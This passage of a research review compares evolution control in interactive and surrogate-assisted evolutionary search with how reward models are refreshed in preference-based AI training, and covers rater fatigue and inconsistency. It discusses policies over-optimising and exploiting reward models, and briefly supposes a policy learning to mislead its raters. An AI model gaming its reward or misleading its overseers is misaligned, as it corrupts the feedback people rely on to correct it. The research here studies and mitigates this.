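- Sort them into clusters and evaluate the one with the best prediction in each.
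- Produce twice as many candidates as usual, discard the half with the worse predictions, and evaluate all the rest. Only these can become parents. This is called pre-selection.

Each method had 1,200 true evaluations on each of three test functions with ten variables. None significantly beat a search without a network on all three, but pre-selection was the most stable. On the Ackley function, it beat the search without a network in almost all of 20 runs, while the results of the other methods varied widely. This is probably because a prediction error under pre-selection can eliminate a good candidate but cannot make a bad one a parent. The same is true of the system that showed users ten candidates out of 200.

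The search can also evaluate whole generations, which suits engineers who can run many simulations in parallel. Jin and Sendhoff divided the search into cycles of a fixed number of generations and let the prediction error in one cycle determine the number of true generations in the next:

true generations = minimum + (error / largest allowed error) × (maximum − minimum),

with the second term rounded down. Suppose each cycle has ten generations, of which at least one and at most nine get true evaluations. If the error is half the largest allowed, the next cycle has 1 + 4 = 5 true generations. If it falls to a tenth of the largest allowed, the next cycle has only one. The minimum is usually one and not zero, because without any true evaluations the program could not tell whether the error had grown.

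The error is measured on the candidates the search is currently producing, so it shows whether the network is accurate where the search needs it to be. Jin and Sendhoff also gave more weight in training to samples in the direction the search was moving. On a turbine blade, their method matched the result of a search without a network and cut the computing time by over 30%. Over 185 generations, it ran the flow simulation 874 times, or for roughly 39% of the candidates if each generation had 12.

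### Refreshing a reward model

A reduction of a third is small compared with the estimate by Christiano and colleagues that a reward model reduces the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. They didn't measure this against a run in which a person supplied every reward. The factor also depends on whether one counts answers or footage watched. An Atari run of 50 million timesteps used 5,500 comparisons, or one answer for about every 9,000 timesteps. Each answer covers two clips of one to two seconds. If the game runs at 15 timesteps per second, raters watched between 0.3% and 0.7% of the footage, a reduction of about 150 to 300 times.

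Either way, the share of the policy's behaviour that people check is much smaller than the share of turbine blades that the flow simulation checked. Most of the rules for choosing which blades to simulate have a counterpart in preference-based training.

| Rule | In evolutionary search | In preference-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Check promising candidates | True evaluation of those with the best predictions | The robot of Akrour and colleagues demonstrated the most promising policy |
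| Check uncertain candidates | True evaluation where several predictors differ | Christiano and colleagues asked about pairs on which several reward models differed |
| Check at intervals | True evaluation of whole generations | Rounds of fresh comparisons, as in the periodic method of Asghari and colleagues |
| Check more when predictions prove wrong | The rule of Jin and Sendhoff | Possible, but the schedules described so far followed a timetable or the model's own uncertainty |
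| Select only checked candidates | Pre-selection | No counterpart during training, because the policy learns from predicted rewards |

*Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking both promising and uncertain candidates. Checking promising ones makes the model more accurate where the search is heading, while checking uncertain ones corrects it in regions the search has not explored. Hu and colleagues got better policies by asking about recent behaviour, which supports checking promising candidates for reward models too.

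The rule based on measured error would be easy to add. Before training on a new batch of comparisons, a developer can check how many the reward model predicts correctly. If the batch has 100 comparisons and the model gets about 70% right, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a fall from 75% to 60% would stand out but a fall to 72% would not. This check can reveal errors that disagreement between reward models can miss, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

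Pre-selection is harder to copy because a policy may receive millions of rewards during training. A developer could still apply it to finished policies by training several versions and having people compare the versions' answers before releasing one.

Jin and colleagues point out that when no new data are available, it is hard to validate a solution before putting it into practice. Training a language model on a fixed set of comparisons has the same drawback.

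### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model that is never updated before the predicted reward is no longer informative. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

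They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To compare them, the researchers measured how far each moved from the original model, using the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, this distance is

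d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation counteracts the improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of ten answers gains 0.90 and the best of 1,000 gains 1.25, but the best of a million gains only 1.02, even though the predicted score keeps rising. In the theoretical model with normally distributed errors, true quality never fell, so the errors of real reward models are evidently more harmful than the ones that model assumes.

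Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not give a better gold score at the same distance from that model, so it worked much like stopping training early.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later tested several reward models at once in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a similar set-up and reversing 25% of the labels in some tests. When they scored answers cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score any model gave, over-optimisation practically disappeared for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

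Ensembles offer less protection if their models make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, all the members shared some errors, and taking the lowest score does not help when every score is too high.

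Fresh labels can correct such errors. In 2026 experiments by Asghari and colleagues, fresh comparisons did much better than a fixed set. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains in quality also shrank. Policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover in later rounds unless training restarted from the original model. A late correction may not undo what the policy has already learned, so the timing of a check matters as well as its accuracy.

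In all these experiments on over-optimisation, a program provided the labels or the final score. The experiments show how a reward model diverges from that program, but they would not reveal any error that the program shares with people.

### AI judges and the cases left to people

The latest substitute, an AI judge, needs no ratings from the user to get started. It is a language model that receives written instructions and two answers, and picks the better answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained two policies to write summaries, the first using an AI judge's choices and the second using human choices. People preferred the first policy's summaries to the starting model's in 71% of comparisons, and the second policy's in 73%.

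Since AI judges do well on many ordinary cases, researchers have tried sending people only the hard ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *RLTHF*:

1. A language model labels all the comparisons.
2. A reward model learns from these labels, and its scores reveal which labels are probably wrong.
3. People correct a selection of those labels, and the reward model trains again.

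On two well-known data sets, one of conversations and one of summaries, this approach matched full human labelling while people labelled only 6% to 7% of the comparisons.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which comparisons would benefit from a human label. A mixture of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels, so the best cases to send to people are not always the most difficult.

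Such methods can miss cases where the AI judge is wrong but its scores show no sign of it. Jin and Sendhoff's network had the same weakness when it fitted its data well but led the search to a false solution. Having people check a random sample of the cases the judge keeps would help. If the judge is wrong in 5% of them, 200 checks would find about ten mistakes, provided the checkers can recognise a mistake.

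### When experts cannot settle the question

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI judges on deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a task that people also find hard. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

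The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the best model was only narrowly better than chance. All the other models were within two standard deviations of chance, and the lowest scored about 41%.

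Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that both the people and the models had too little time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, and scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

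The 77% figure also overstates the experts' reliability, because it applies to pairs on which one of them was confident and saw a large difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal (17%), which discussion can fix. Others came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%), or from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).

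Evolution control, which sets rules for when to check a substitute and on which candidates, is less useful when people's ratings are unreliable. Engineers designing a turbine blade can trust the flow simulation, even though it is slow. The rules also transfer well to tasks such as judging a robot's backflip, where a person's answer is more reliable than the model's prediction. But when a person's answer is close to chance, sending the hard cases to people replaces one unreliable label with another.

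The rule based on measured error can lead to too many questions or too few. If raters answer almost at random, the reward model will keep failing to predict their answers, and the rule will require the maximum number of questions without improving the model much. If raters share the reward model's mistake, perhaps because the policy has learned to mislead them, the measured error will be small and the rule will reduce the number of questions.

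Better human judgements would help more than a better schedule, but they are hard to obtain. After discussion, the researchers agreed on 49% of the 353 comparisons, slightly less than before. They agreed on 68% of the comparisons where the first researcher reported strong confidence, but there were only 65 of these.

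## Studies of human raters: fatigue and inconsistency

The researchers who compared safety proposals had a hard question to answer, but people also give unreliable answers to easier questions when they are tired or bored, or their standards have changed since they last answered. Researchers in interactive evolution have long tried to make rating less tiring, usually for one person in one sitting. Evidence about people who rate for weeks comes mainly from those who label data for AI systems.

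### Coarser scales and simpler screens

Scoring images out of 100 is tiring because a user may have to choose between 62 and 63, a difference nobody can reliably perceive. Takagi described tests with people in which scoring on five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. However, fewer levels mean coarser rounding. If five levels divide a 100-point range evenly, candidates worth 61 and 79 get the same score. In a simulation, this rounding made the search significantly worse only after tens or hundreds of generations, and users normally stop within 10 or 20.

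Training runs for AI systems are much longer, so losses late in a run might matter more. But a reward model combines many ratings, which recovers some of the detail. If 60% of raters give an answer a four and 40% give it a five, it averages 4.4. It will rank above an answer that averages 4.1, even though most raters gave each a four.

Sounds are more tiring to rate than pictures because users have to remember them. Takagi summarised three tests in which people judged different ways of processing recorded speech:

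- Using the same recording throughout made the candidates easy to compare but bored the users. Giving each candidate a randomly chosen recording had the opposite effect. The best method was to use one recording for a whole generation and a new one for the next.
- Marking the best sound so far, and letting users replay it whenever they liked, worked significantly better than making them remember it.
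- Playing the next sound automatically after each rating worked better than offering 20 buttons and letting users choose what to hear.

Extra work in each round can also be worthwhile. In a test of building a face from memory, users could lock a feature they thought was right, such as the nose, so that breeding would not change it. Each step took 30% longer, but the search finished sooner, and the final face was significantly closer to the target.

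Like the display ordered by predicted score, a method for speeding up the search worked in simulation but not with people. The program fitted a simple surface with a single peak to the ratings so far and added the candidate at the peak to the population. According to Pei and Takagi, this carries little risk because the new candidate replaces only the worst one. The method made the search significantly faster on seven mathematical test functions, especially in early generations, but it did not significantly reduce people's fatigue when they used it to draw faces.

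That test used only face drawing, so the method may help on other tasks. But a simulation can measure only how many ratings a method saves, not how tiring each rating is or whether a user notices that a session is two rounds shorter. This limit also applies to the query savings measured with simulated raters in preference-based training.

### Comparing two at a time

Comparing two candidates is usually easier than scoring one, and two short films can play side by side. In a knockout tournament, the user compares pairs and the winners go on to the next round. Sixteen candidates need 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons, and the program scores each candidate by the round it reached.

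The ranking below the winner is unreliable, as in a sports tournament. With a random draw of 16, the second-best candidate meets the best one before the final 7 times in 15, even if the user never makes a mistake. The ranking is fairer if the user also estimates how much better the winner of each pair is, but this adds to the user's task. For example, if the champion gets 10 points and beat its first opponent by 1, that opponent gets 9.

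*Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) proposed a method that needs no such ranking. Differential evolution gives every parent one offspring. To create it, the program takes the difference between the genes of two candidates, adds part of that difference to a third candidate, and mixes the result with the parent's genes. The user compares each parent with its offspring, and the better one survives. With 16 candidates, a generation takes 16 comparisons.

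Takagi and Pallez tested differential evolution with paired comparisons on a program that imitated a user's taste with four overlapping peaks. With 16 candidates, it became significantly better than the alternatives after about ten generations on the simplest problem, but only after about 40 on the harder ones, by which point most users would have stopped. The version they tested also builds its offspring from the best candidate in the population, but comparing parents with offspring does not identify that candidate. Takagi and Pallez considered it obvious that paired comparison reduces fatigue and left tests with people for later.

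### Comparing groups of clips

Paired comparison can be easy but dull. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets a rater compare two groups of clips at once. A circular chart sorts the clips by similarity. The rater chooses two groups, removes any clip that does not belong, and marks the better group. The program turns this one judgement into several preferences between clips.

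Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this tool and ordinary paired comparison, for 21 minutes each, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in the same time | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

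The difference in reward was not statistically significant with ten people, although groups produced the better policy in seven of ten cases. In a separate simulation, the group method earned 69% more reward on average across six tasks. When both methods used the same number of preferences, the remaining advantage was not significant, so much of the benefit seems to come from having more preferences.

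Comparing groups of clips should reduce errors because random errors in the rater's impressions of single clips partly cancel out. Suppose one clip is better than another by 1, and the rater's impression of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The rater will choose wrongly 24% of the time. If the rater averaged independent impressions of four such clips on each side, the error rate would fall to 8%. The actual improvement was much smaller, probably because people glance over a group instead of judging each clip separately. A careless judgement is also more harmful with groups, since it produces several wrong preferences at once.

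Participants rated the group tool as more efficient and useful than paired comparison, but harder to use. One called paired comparison "slightly boring and repetitive", while another, who had trained the best policy, found the group tool more mentally demanding. A 21-minute session is too short to show which method would be more tiring over a working day. The participants were experts who liked controlling what they compared, unlike the users in Takagi's sound test, who did better when the program chose for them.

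### Tired raters who keep answering

A tired user of interactive evolution stops. A hired rater has a quota or is paid by the hour, and someone else will use the result, so a tired rater may keep answering but less carefully. Those worse answers go into the same data set as the rater's better ones.

A developer can make up for random mistakes by buying more answers to each question, but the number needed rises quickly with the error rate. If raters are wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 3% of the time. If fatigue doubles their error rate to 20%, it takes seven raters to be that reliable.

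*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between raters fell over a long labelling project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, they went from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means that two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last.

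Two of the three students also began to give longer runs of the same label. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. However, with the mix of labels in the final data set, a careful rater who saw the tweets in random order would have an average run of about 1.6 by chance. The late runs are only a little longer than that, and a batch with more neutral tweets would also lengthen them.

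The students' speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

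| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 65 |

In the last batch, the average gap was over 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines led the students to spread their work over more days, and that students who label a tweet around the same time are more likely to be in a similar state and apply similar standards. They recommend that all raters finish a batch within a set period.

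This might not help as much as the table suggests. Most of the long gaps came late in the project, when the students may also have been tired of it. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could mean that they were working side by side and talking, although the software hid their labels from each other. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. With only three raters, the study is better evidence that quality can decline unnoticed than of why it declines. The decline could go unnoticed because agreement over the whole project was still 76, which counts as excellent by the usual convention.

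Researchers have also looked for ways to detect fatigue directly. In *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007) proposed replacing ratings with a camera that tracks the user's eyes, on the assumption that people look longer at what they like. The camera could also detect boredom, because a bored user would spend less time on each generation, though a user who has nearly found what they want may also speed up. The researchers simulated the camera by having users move a mouse to wherever they were looking, and reported no quantitative results.

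Fatigue may also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged stress, such as from reading about abuse or suicide all day, may start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may all shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings would not remove the error.

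Their calculation shows how a small shift in ratings could grow during training. Suppose two answers are equally good, and raters under stress supply 20% of the comparisons. If stress makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer answer, that answer wins 53% of all comparisons instead of 50%, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the other. Suppose training then maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with a strength of 0.1, for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the optimal policy would give the warmer one 77% of the time.

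These numbers are only illustrations. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence that it has changed preference ratings. Their hypothesis predicts that a rater's preference for comforting answers will increase with exposure to disturbing material. Testing this would require each rater's work history, which companies do not normally publish. They also plan a pilot study on three versions of an open model, which can show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether tired or distressed raters caused that style.

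### When a person's standards change

People may contradict themselves even when they are not tired. In interactive evolution, a user's rating scale shifts between generations, and users may also change their minds about what they want. Some interactive searches remove old answers for this reason.

NEMO-II looks for the trade-off a user likes best. It collects pairwise comparisons and considers every scoring rule that fits them all (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023, *RIGA*). If a user prefers A to B, then B to C, and later C to A, no scoring rule can fit all three answers, so NEMO-II drops the oldest comparisons until the rest are consistent. Here it would discard the user's preference for A over B.

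This works well if the user has changed their mind. If they clicked the wrong option by accident, the program keeps the mistake and discards a correct answer. A contradiction can also mean that the scoring rule is too simple. For example, a weighted sum of price and comfort cannot describe every preference for a balance between the two. NEMO-II can therefore switch to a more flexible rule that allows the objectives to interact.

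*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a search designed to discard old answers only when preferences have changed. In each of nine rounds, a decision-maker ranks five solutions. The program then identifies which objectives seem to explain the latest ranking. If these include an objective that the search was not already using, the program treats this as a change in preferences and discards the earlier rankings.

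The researchers tested this with simulated decision-makers whose preferences changed once, in the third round, by amounts ranging from nothing to a complete swap of the objectives that mattered. They compared three policies: keeping all the rankings, keeping only the latest one, and discarding old ones when the program detected a change. The third policy led to the best final solutions, and its advantage was clearest when the change was large. Keeping only the latest ranking was the worst policy in every case. It left the program very little to learn from, because one ranking of five solutions gives only ten pairwise comparisons, while nine rankings give 90.

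Reward models based on the Bradley-Terry model predict probabilities, so they can fit contradictory answers by compromising between them. Suppose a rater chooses the shorter answer 80% of the time in March and the longer one 80% of the time in April. With equal numbers of comparisons from both months, the model learns that length makes no difference, even though it affected the rater's choices in both months. Two groups of people with opposite tastes would produce the same result, as would raters who chose at random.

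When raters' answers conflict, the developer has to find out why, because each cause needs a different remedy. If one person has changed their mind, the developer can drop the old answers, as an interactive search does. If two groups disagree, dropping the older answers could remove one group's views. If the raters are guessing, neither set of answers is worth keeping. The developer cannot identify the cause from the comparisons alone, so the data set also needs to record who gave each answer and when, and to include some repeated questions.

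### Ratings without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used repeated or similar questions to examine two existing data sets. PRISM contains people's scores for answers from AI models, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. Both use scales of up to 100 points.

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

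These percentages depend heavily on the definition. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If these differences are normally distributed around zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size. The standard deviation itself is therefore more informative than the percentage. Fifteen points is also less than one step on a five-level scale, so some of the inconsistency may come from asking people for more precision than they have, as Takagi's tests would suggest.

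The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of those pairs, the two requests differ in meaning, so one should get a higher score. On the three pairs that mean the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

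PRISM includes cases in which someone rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the ratings differed by 15 points or more and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 57% | The same reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
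| Preference constructed on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement error | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Real but unsettled preference | 2% | Agreement with a statement about leaders of insurrections got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

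The distinction between the first two types comes from research on opinion surveys and decision-making. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway. A constructed preference has some basis, but depends on what the person notices at the time. Someone may like the neutral reply one day because it is balanced and dislike it another day because it seems evasive. A stable preference should stay the same when the day, wording or order changes.

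In interactive evolution, forming preferences during the session is part of the process. If a user discovers that they like insect shapes, that is fine, because the result only has to please them. It is more of a problem when a developer treats a rater's passing reaction as a lasting human value and trains a model on it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of this removal, but in the detailed results it is the difference between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by about half as much.

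Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards permissive judgements and not just random noise. Another possible explanation is that raters who find everything harmful score almost every request close to 100, which leaves them little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency would keep them. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

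They also discuss several objections to their argument:

- Better statistical models could absorb the errors, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. The researchers reply that such models treat a missing opinion and a context-dependent one as different amounts of the same noise.
- Mistakes may average out over a large data set. This is true of independent errors, but not if a certain wording pushes many people in the same direction.
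- The raters may simply not have paid attention. Yet inconsistencies also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and a rater's personal characteristics explained little of the variation.
- Repeating questions is expensive. The researchers suggest repeating only a small sample, although they do not know how large it would have to be.

In classifying the 44 cases, the researchers decided between "no preference" and "constructed" mainly by whether the content gave people something to have an opinion about. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content fell into the first group therefore follows largely from how they defined that group. Scores on a 100-point scale may also overstate the problem for RLHF, which usually asks people to compare two answers. The researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

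Consistency checks don't detect differences in how raters interpret the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may take it to mean "emotionally supportive", yet each can still rate consistently. To find such differences, researchers have to ask raters how they understand the instructions or compare patterns of answers between groups.

### What wrong labels do to training

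Random mistakes by raters mostly compress a reward model's scale. Suppose raters choose the worse clip 10% of the time even on the easiest pairs. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(9), or about 2.2, so the reward model will never learn a larger gap between two clips, however different they are. It still ranks the clips correctly, but it understates how much better the best behaviour is.

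Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This allows for only a 5% error rate, because half of the random answers would be right by luck. If raters actually err 10% of the time, the allowance raises the largest reward gap from 2.2 to 2.8, which still compresses the scale. The rater in the B-Pref benchmark who gave wrong answers 10% of the time therefore made twice as many mistakes on easy pairs as the allowance covers, and such mistakes often damaged the trained policy.

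The harm also varies between tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had policies imitate an expert player on nine Atari games, then trained them with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They compared labels from human contractors with labels from a program that knew the score. Human labels did better in Beamrider, about as well in most of the other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

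Ibarz and colleagues found that Montezuma's Revenge was especially sensitive to wrong labels. This is probably because players can go a long time without scoring. Suppose only 1% of 6,800 comparisons include a clip in which the player scores, so only 68 carry useful information. If raters wrongly state a preference in 5% of the rest, they add about 337 meaningless preferences, five times the number of useful ones. The same error rate would matter far less in a game where players score often.

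Mistakes caused only part of the difference. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death. They also preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the policy repeated a fruitless movement because it kept earning approval. Christiano and colleagues had found that similar encouragement sped up learning in the driving game Enduro, so departing from the official score is not always harmful. The human results in the 2018 study came from single runs, which makes the comparison for any one game uncertain.

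Rater errors also affect which pairs to ask about, because pairs on which several reward models disagree can look almost identical to a person. If raters are wrong on 10% of ordinary pairs but 30% of these, reducing the error rate of a majority vote to about 3% takes three answers for an ordinary pair and 21 for one of these. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random, so they went back to random selection.

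Giving raters a way to decline a question can help. The contractors in both Atari studies had this option. Without it, a guess would have counted as a preference. Surveys have the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of answers can change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know".

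## Rating schedules in systems used at scale

Developers of working systems usually settle on one rating schedule instead of comparing several in experiments, and they change the model, the raters and the instructions as they go. Their reports therefore show which schedules are workable, but rarely whether another would have worked better.

### A screensaver bred by its audience

In 1999, the programmer and artist Scott Draves created Electric Sheep, a screensaver that shows abstract animations called sheep. Each sheep is generated from a string of 120 numbers. *The Interpretation of Dreams*, by Draves, describes how the system worked in 2003. Computers running the screensaver shared the work of drawing the frames, and a central server sent the finished animations to all of them. Viewers could press the up arrow key to vote for the sheep on their screen or the down arrow key to vote against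 it. Popular sheep lived longer and were more likely to breed.

The server adds sheep one at a time, about every five minutes, rather than in generations. It has room for about 30, so a sheep stays there for two and a half hours on average. Votes for a sheep can influence breeding only during that time. But each viewer's computer stores about 100 sheep, so some votes probably arrive after the server has deleted the sheep.

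Sharing the work among many people avoids tiring a single user. *WebAL Comes of Age* (Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues) describes an earlier project, International Interactive Genetic Art, which started in 1994 and used the average of web visitors' ratings as fitness. Its second version ran for nearly 4,000 generations of ten images, about 200 times Takagi's upper limit for one session.

A large audience does not guarantee many votes per candidate. Computers at 4,900 internet addresses downloaded sheep in the first 12 days of March 2003. A server producing one sheep every five minutes would make about 3,500 in that time. For every sheep to get ten votes, each address would have had to send about seven votes on average over the 12 days.

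Pooling votes also changes whose tastes guide the search. SBART serves the person using it, and Picbreeder let visitors with different tastes follow different branches. Electric Sheep has one flock for everyone, so the people who vote shape what everyone else sees. In 2003, few if any Linux users could vote with the arrow keys, so the votes came mainly from Mac and Windows users. In the VICE interview *do cyborgs dream of electric sheep*, Draves pointed out that viewers don't have to do anything. A sheep may therefore get no votes because viewers found it dull or because no one was watching.

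Some users designed sheep by hand and added them to the population, which gave them more influence than voting could. After studying 11 weeks of operation, Draves concluded in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (2005) that the system worked more as an amplifier of its human designers' creativity than as an optimiser.

### Asking while a language model trains

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues also collected ratings continuously in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first projects to train a language model on human preferences. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a certain style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four continuations or summaries of each text. Each choice settles three of the six pairwise comparisons, and the rater reads the original text only once.

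A formula set the number of answers (labels) that had to arrive before training could reach a given point:

labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²),

where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the total, and t is the fraction of the run completed. If there were too few labels, training paused until the raters caught up. After the initial set, the formula puts 19% of the labels in the first tenth of the run, 75% in the first half and 1% in the last tenth. The smooth version of the Atari schedule that Christiano and colleagues used gives 29%, 75% and 4%, so both schedules ask most of their questions early. The program retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time on all the labels so far.

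For the story styles, 5,000 labels collected beforehand worked as well as 5,000 collected during training. For the summaries, with 60,000 labels, raters preferred the policy trained on labels collected during training for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Repeating runs with human raters was expensive, and results varied considerably between runs. On the Reddit posts, raters preferred a policy trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so the 64% result is weak evidence for collecting labels during training.

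Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided against continuous collection for their future work, because a fault in any part of the system stopped the whole training run and label quality was hard to maintain. By the time they identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They also noticed too late that raters were favouring summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, possibly because copying is quick to check.

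They recommended working in batches instead, much like the periodic method that Asghari and colleagues later tested. Batches restore something like the generations of interactive evolution and leave time between rounds to check the raters' work.

### A new model every week

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed a similar plan at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers collected about 162,000 comparisons in three stages:

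- 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness, using replies from the starting model.
- 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness, using replies that a reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16.
- 22,000 for helpfulness over about five weeks, using policies already trained on human preferences. The researchers replaced these policies roughly once a week.

In the last stage, they added each week's comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models and then trained new policies. They wanted comparisons of very good replies because the earlier data had few of them and the reward models were less reliable at judging them. The final reward model predicted workers' choices correctly 74% of the time in the first set, 70% in the second and 67% in the third, so the choices became harder to predict as the replies improved.

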